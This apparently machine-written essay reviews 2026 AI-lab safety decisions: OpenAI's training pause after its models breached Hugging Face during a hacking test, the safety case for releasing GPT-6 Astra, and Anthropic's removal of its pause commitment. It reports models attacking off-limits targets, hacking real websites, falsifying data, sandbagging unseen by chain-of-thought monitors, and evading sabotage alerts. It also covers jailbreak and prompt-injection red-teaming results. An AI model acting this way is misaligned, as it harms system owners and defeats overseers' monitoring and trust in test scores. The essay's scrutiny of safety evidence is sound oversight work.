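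OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The models in the July incident were taking a hacking test. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but hadn't applied them to the hacking test.

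Soon afterwards, OpenAI got worrying test results from Astra, a coming model that had played no part in the incident. The two problems led to overlapping restrictions:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, until it had safer arrangements. Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. |
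| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules. |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. |
| 28 August | Restarted that run. |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. |
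| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra. |

Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability. Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, but thought it didn't need to pause.

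OpenAI said that the new security work delayed its research, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to safer systems. But the company kept developing its customer products and running smaller-scale training during the two-week pause.

### Did OpenAI know in advance what would end the pause?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule is only partly an exit condition, because the framework left OpenAI to decide later what those safeguards would be.

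OpenAI also applied the rule project by project, pausing the Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements and letting the rest continue. This is a fairly lenient reading of "halt", although OpenAI did act on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had published no condition for ending a pause of that kind.

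On 18 August, ten days before it restarted its largest run, OpenAI published some of its new requirements. Projects that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation. OpenAI was redesigning its networks so that a single breach wouldn't give a model access to the internet. Monitoring had to cover all use of Astra with tools. An outside auditor could check each of these measures.

The conditions for restarting that run were much vaguer. OpenAI wanted to assess how models behaved in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". Alignment here means a model does what people intend and accepts their oversight. OpenAI didn't name a test or a passing score. When it restarted the run, it said only that it had put the new safety and security requirements in place.

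OpenAI published a far more precise procedure for pausing activity than for resuming it. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Staff can follow that rule under pressure, and a reviewer can later check whether they did.

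The restart on 28 August is the least well documented decision in the episode. OpenAI published a great deal about Astra in September, but the run it restarted was meant to produce future versions of Astra. Good results from one model are weak evidence about a more capable successor that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI also didn't say who approved the restart.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted how quickly OpenAI moved afterwards. The company disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August. Mowshowitz worked out that by 1 September it had 10,000 agents using that model to work on a mathematics problem, and argued that nobody could have known by then whether the model was aligned. He wrote that if a new generation takes days to train, a pause of a few weeks won't mean very much.

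OpenAI could fairly reply that isolation and monitoring give it some protection even while a model's character is uncertain. But that protection depends heavily on how good the monitoring is, and OpenAI's own results for Astra were worrying in this respect.

### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had good reason to rate Astra Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser to attack, with experts supervising but offering no hints. Astra found unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

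To justify releasing such a model, OpenAI had to show that people couldn't easily misuse it and that it wouldn't launch attacks itself. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, on a range of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak prompts asking for hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
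| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Severe misbehaviour flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

All of these results favour Astra, but some are better evidence than others.

The jailbreak test exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly, as in the mental-health tests of 2025. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to train Astra. The test also left out the classifiers that protect the finished product. The test supports the claim that Astra itself is harder to jailbreak, though about one prompt in 12 still worked.

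The test with a planted target is more relevant to the pause. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking test that its models were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It added an easier target outside the assignment to see whether a model stuck on the assigned problems would attack it. Sol attacked it in 56% of runs according to OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, 55.4% according to the system card, and 59.6% in a later run of an updated test. Astra never attacked the planted target, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

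OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to imitate this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally. On 9 September it added a caution to the system card. The test involved only two planted services and unusually difficult problems, so a score of zero is limited evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

### What 34 flags against 73 can prove

The coding comparison is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn. Both models then produced that turn while another AI model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor graded each result from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

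Astra received 34 flags at this level (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the two models were equally likely to be flagged and each flag was independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance well under once in 1,000 times. Less serious flags were also rarer for Astra, at 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol, though Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

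The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may miss more. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to detect a severe action by Astra as one by Sol, Astra's 34 flags would represent about as much misbehaviour as Sol's 73.

A drop that large seems unlikely for severe actions, such as deleting someone's data, because a monitor can often recognise them without reading the model's reasoning. Deception is harder to spot, so the fall in flags for it is weaker evidence. Deliberate underperformance is also hard to spot, and flags for it rose from one to five.

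Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that suspicion of a test explains the difference, but it can't account for cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

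OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, lists the problem among the seven most important facts about the launch. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating.

In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities.

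This matters because OpenAI uses test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. A hidden ability wouldn't have affected Astra's cybersecurity rating, which was already at the highest level. But OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. There is no evidence that Astra deliberately lowered those scores, and for some of the biology tests OpenAI also used a version trained not to refuse. Still, the experiment is a reason to trust low scores less.

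Other results were mixed. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, the model sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert in the company's real monitoring system. A more sensitive monitor that checked both reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. In another experiment, telling Astra about a monitor that checked its reasoning made that monitor less effective, even though nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A monitor that also checked its actions caught every case.

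OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. It therefore thinks the danger may mostly involve tasks simple enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. But the range of such tasks is growing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that the 31-minute figure might be inflated if Astra had seen similar problems in training.

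OpenAI defended the release by saying that most of these experiments involved explicit instructions to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. Both points are fair, but the second does little to justify the release. Monitoring is meant to catch a model whose training has failed, so evidence that the training worked doesn't make up for a weaker monitor. Some of that evidence also came from the monitor.

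OpenAI promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't publish the limit. A number would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise when the next model arrives.

### What the UK institute and other outsiders found

The UK institute had recently recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

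For Astra, the institute simulated a difficult hacking test in which the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. Everything was fake, including the outside projects Astra could attack. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 runs.

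These results fit OpenAI's claim that Astra respects explicit restrictions much better than they fit its claim that Astra stays within the scope of a task. In both the institute's test and OpenAI's planted-target test, the model had to work out for itself that some targets were off limits. It never attacked an off-limits target in OpenAI's test, but did so in about one in eight of the institute's runs. OpenAI based its test on its own incident and the institute drew on different incidents, so the institute's test is a valuable check on whether the improvement was general.

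Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also frequently noted that the setting might be simulated. The finding is less alarming if Astra attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real. But the institute pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before causing incidents there. It was still running experiments to settle the question when OpenAI released Astra.

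Several other organisations tested the model before its release:

| Tester | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | In one simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but didn't break any fully hardened target |
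| SecureBio | Safeguards against biological misuse | Astra refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%, and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99% |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in web pages and files | Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, against 27% for Sol |
| Four private red-teaming companies | Jailbreaks | None met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak |

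The outside testing was extensive, but some of it was hurried. Apollo had only three days, and warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Astra had mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. The UK institute didn't have time to finish testing whether monitors could follow Astra during long tasks with tools, where OpenAI most needed the monitors to work.

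OpenAI published these results in its system card on the day it released Astra to the public. The testers could raise concerns with the company beforehand, but other researchers could not examine the evidence until then.

### Mowshowitz's objection and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", but Mowshowitz thought the tests couldn't support this claim. He was especially troubled by the scores of zero, because they came from situations in which a misbehaving model would almost certainly be caught. A sudden fall from 55% to zero might mean that Astra had learned to recognise such situations and behave well only in them.

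Mowshowitz said he would have welcomed a fall of about 50% to 75%, in line with Astra's improvement elsewhere. The coding comparison showed 53% fewer severe flags, which is within that range, and he regarded it as a sign of progress. He therefore objects to how much OpenAI inferred from the most artificial tests.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a related explanation, that OpenAI may have trained away specific kinds of misbehaviour without changing their underlying cause. He thought Astra was probably more aligned than Sol, but wanted independent researchers to examine OpenAI's training methods. Behavioural tests alone can't easily distinguish a model that no longer tends to cheat from one that cheats only when the chance of being caught appears low.

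Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques developed long before the Hugging Face incident. He pointed out that Astra had also improved in simulated deployment and realistic computer work, where it still made mistakes. Chen accepted that models' awareness of being tested was a real difficulty and that the system card should have explained the source of the improvements better. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to state which tests it had built after training and what a score of zero couldn't establish.

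OpenAI is more convincing about ordinary use. Astra improved on many different tests, including some that closely resemble real work, and recognising tests is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Mowshowitz agreed that Astra was much safer than Sol for practical purposes. He is more convincing about rare, high-stakes situations where a model might have a reason to misbehave and a good chance of hiding it. OpenAI's favourable results mostly don't address those situations, but the UK institute's findings and the decline in monitoring are relevant to them.

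Mowshowitz didn't think releasing Astra was irresponsible, but he did think it was irresponsible to describe the model as so well aligned. That seems about right. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and it extended its monitoring to most of the ways customers could use Astra with tools. These measures made the release easier to defend, but they did less to justify restarting a training run for a more capable model.

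### Who approved the release, and what happened to the new framework

OpenAI followed its usual procedure. The Safety Advisory Group read an internal report on Astra's safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient. The system card doesn't name the people involved, record any disagreement, or mention any outside body whose consent OpenAI needed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes.

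When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it would publish these safeguards reports alongside new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. For Astra, it published a summary and withheld details that could help attackers. Withholding those details is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI didn't say whether any outside reviewer had read the full report and agreed with its conclusion.

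On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework now that models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The new version would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and OpenAI intended to involve outside organisations.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, explains how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them after release, but it is not a new framework. The April 2025 text therefore still seems to apply, including its rule that a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI has since restarted its largest run and released its first Critical model without publishing the standard it should use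 to decide when the next pause can end.

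## Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026, six months before OpenAI paused part of its training, Anthropic withdrew its published rule for when it would pause. No Claude model changed as a result, because the rule covered a situation that hadn't arisen yet, in which Anthropic could build a dangerous model but couldn't make it safe enough.

### The promise of 2023

The rule dated from the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. No AI company had published a safety framework of this kind before. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments:

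1. It would test its models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to apply a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model.
3. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until they were.

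This gave Anthropic a condition for starting a pause and one for ending it. But the company had defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, so nobody could yet say what would end a pause at a higher level.

The commitment also had an exception, which at first let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version extended the exception to cases where any rival was passing, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

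### Smaller changes before the large one

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table draws mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced the if-then commitments and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is far from a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
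| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added and split thresholds; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause; added roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
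| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; let Risk Reports stop up to 30 days before publication |

In March 2025, about two months before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic dropped a promise that had mattered to people who defended the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had told a critic that by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would have set the conditions for halting after ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

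In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's parameters. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. Critics said Anthropic had narrowed a security requirement just before it had to meet it, and the changelog supports this criticism.

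Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. It said the few employees capable of stealing the model add little risk. This ranking is reasonable, but a single employee who leaked the model online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't recall it. Anthropic's argument depends on how likely such a leak is, and the changelog doesn't include an estimate.

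### What version 3.0 removed

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the language about pausing and stopped specifying safeguards more than one level ahead. It also moved protection against theft by governments from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also deleted a threshold for AI research ability, a change that got less attention. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

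Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public lost less analysis than it might seem. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protection. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside review

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of Anthropic's goals. Early goals included experimental security projects, a way of finding more jailbreaks than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty do, and central records of all its critical AI development. Anthropic says these aren't hard commitments, though it will try not to lower goals just because it can't meet them. By April 2026 it had met two goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were fairly easy to verify, but neither is evidence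 that Anthropic's models are better protected.

Risk Reports are more demanding. Anthropic has to assess the overall risk from its models, including those used only inside the company if they add significantly to it, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it found the risk unacceptable. Now it can report a high risk and continue if it explains why.

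Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. A heavily redacted report on a model that is dangerous only in biology therefore needs no review unless the Trust asks for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see an almost complete text and are asked to publish their findings within 30 days. But they receive the report around the same time as the board and the Trust, after the chief executive has approved it, so their findings will usually come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

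### What Anthropic still promises if its rivals behave well

An appendix to the policy contains the remaining promises to delay. "Highly capable" here means past the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one or loses its significant lead |
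| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic says it is preparing for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The table has no row for that situation, and Anthropic does not promise to delay if it arises. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it could still decide not to.

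Even a large lead gives only temporary protection. Anthropic may end the delay once a competitor catches up, although its own model would be no safer than before.

### Anthropic's reasons, and who approved the change

In its announcement, Anthropic said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.

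This is evidence about how well anyone can measure the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Anthropic had previously treated the same uncertainty as a reason for caution and applied safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The other reasons concerned competition and practical difficulty. Governments had been slow to act, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These serious difficulties made the restriction hard to keep, but they don't make a dangerous model less dangerous.

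Another reason Williams and Freund describe is that the commitment gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a high threshold, since crossing one could force a long pause. Any system in which a company evaluates itself and is penalized for a bad result has this flaw. Removing the pause is one way to fix it, but Anthropic could have kept the pause and let someone else do the evaluation.

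Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, led the work on the new version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them. Nobody outside the company had to agree to this change, and neither the announcement nor the changelog records how the directors voted or what the Trust advised.

### Was the old policy a promise?

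Many critics were angrier about how Anthropic's staff had described the policy than about the new text. Mowshowitz collects their accounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy.

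Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, and that he never claimed Anthropic wouldn't move them. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do, and they can't learn that from a line the company can move at any time. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to the change, also think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

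Some critics saw this as part of a pattern. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, said Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI. When it did, the scaling policy became the new reassurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice how often such cynicism turns out to be right.

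The underlying objection is that a promise is useful only if it holds when keeping it becomes hard. Anthropic kept this one while that was easy and dropped it before it could force a pause. Mowshowitz adds that the old exception let Anthropic follow a careless rival past a threshold, when Anthropic would add little risk, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross it first. He is right about a close race, but if Anthropic were far ahead, the new policy's appendix would still require a delay.

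The policy did constrain Anthropic in some ways. Anthropic credits it with forcing the company to develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and staff had to treat those safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Anthropic kept the commitment when it could do so without too much difficulty, but dropped it when keeping it might have required an open-ended pause. Other voluntary commitments are probably similar: useful for getting companies to build ordinary safeguards, but unreliable for getting them to stop development.

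Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was worried about gradual escalation. A threshold forces a company to make a decision at a particular moment. Without one, each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and no single step causes alarm. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had a similar weakness.

### Would a lone pause have helped?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing while other developers continue could make the world less safe. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy.

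To see when this argument works, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if a careful developer stays in the lead and 5% if a careless one takes over. Pausing to improve safeguards would cut the careful developer's 2% to 1%, but with a 25% chance of losing the lead, the average risk would be 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, the same as without the pause. The pause reduces risk if the chance of losing the lead is below 25% and increases it if the chance is higher.

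Anthropic is therefore right that an unconditional promise to pause could be harmful. But the example also shows that the harm depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the rivals are, and Anthropic published no estimate of either. Its argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks than against one of years. OpenAI paused in August and still released a leading model in September. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time while it assessed a dangerous model and told governments what it had found.

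The example also leaves out how a pause would affect others. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and could have prompted others to act. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without producing similar reports.

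Their overall view nonetheless became more positive as they studied the change. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old exception allowed it not to. If it had used that exception under pressure, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a company that admits what it won't do. Critics mostly accept this argument. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but thought people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. That seems right, because a company that faces no consequences for dropping one commitment has less reason to keep the next.

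Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved partly in that direction. In June, its research institute argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* called for the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

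### One threshold that decides a great deal

Under the new policy, the threshold for automated AI research determines when an outside review can become mandatory without a request from the Trust, and when Anthropic's main promises about competitors apply. Anthropic changed the threshold's definition twice in five months.

A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of progress itself, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in the combined effect of computing power and better methods, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

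In July, Anthropic added that AI progress must actually speed up for the threshold to be crossed. Suppose the easy discoveries are gone, so researchers working without AI could now achieve only a threefold gain in a year, and AI tools restore the earlier ninefold gain. The tools have doubled the pace compared with working without them, but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The definition is coherent, but it also means that Anthropic could hand over a large part of its research to AI without triggering the stricter rules.

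The May change to the biology threshold raises a similar question. Mowshowitz notes that the threshold now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways a model might help create a new weapon. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and judged that it fell short of the threshold, though less clearly than earlier models. There is no evidence that the old wording would have led to a different judgment. But when a company redefines a limit shortly before applying it to a new product, it should publish the result under both definitions.

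### How the new system has worked so far

The first Risk Report came out with version 3.0. Although the policy didn't require a review, Anthropic asked METR to examine the section on automated research, where Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. In its review, published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

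METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The review shows that an outsider can find important errors. But some of the reassuring evidence emerged only after the model's release, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

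The second report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI disclosed its own pause four days later.

To assess the danger from misaligned models, Anthropic divided their faults into three kinds: known faults, hidden faults that would appear in many situations, and hidden faults that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, it considered how likely the fault is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. The product of these three is the expected harm. Anthropic argued that the expected harm from each kind was small, but it did not put numbers on most of the steps.

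Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other conclusions depend on the claim that current models can't secretly plan or act without leaving signs it would notice. Mowshowitz doubted that the company would notice. He pointed to a set of tests in which Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosures. It also admitted in the report that its internal monitoring has gaps a model could predict and is simple to switch off.

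Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents, and applied the higher rating to February as well. It does not define these terms precisely, and Mowshowitz would have leaned toward "medium". Under the policy, the higher rating does not automatically require any decision, which is very close to what Painter had warned about. Anthropic did pause its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones, but it did so in response to the incidents themselves.

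The report still made Anthropic considerably more open. It revealed a system called Model 2, which Anthropic was using heavily for coding and other internal work but had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Without the Risk Reports, outsiders might not have known that the model existed. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but wrote that he had been wrong about them.

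Anthropic also published test scores that outsiders can track. On a test of diagnosing real problems from Anthropic's past research, Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. If a later model reaches that level and Anthropic agrees that it has crossed the threshold, the promises about competitors will apply. An outside review will be compulsory only if the report on that model is also heavily redacted or the Trust asks for one.

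## OpenAI's rule that a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards

On 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which allows it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a model carelessly. OpenAI also changed the test that a dangerous model must pass before release and stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could hold up a release.

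### From a score to a judgment

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It planned to test each model with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing only those that scored high or below.

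OpenAI graded a model medium for weapons if it helped existing experts create a known threat, and high if it helped anyone with basic training in a relevant field do so. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI couldn't release a model that still gave people with only basic training this kind of help when its safeguards were on.

OpenAI (2025) restated the rule in a February 2025 progress report for the Paris AI summit. Two months later, the company dropped the low and medium grades. It may now release a model with High capability once the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

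This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule also let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its score down, and OpenAI counted limiting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard. The new rule changes how the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI previously reran the capability tests on the protected model, a method it called "flawed". It didn't explain why, but one obvious problem is that a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, even though a single good jailbreak may bring the knowledge back. OpenAI now intends to measure how hard the refusals are to break and how quickly monitoring catches misuse, which makes more sense.

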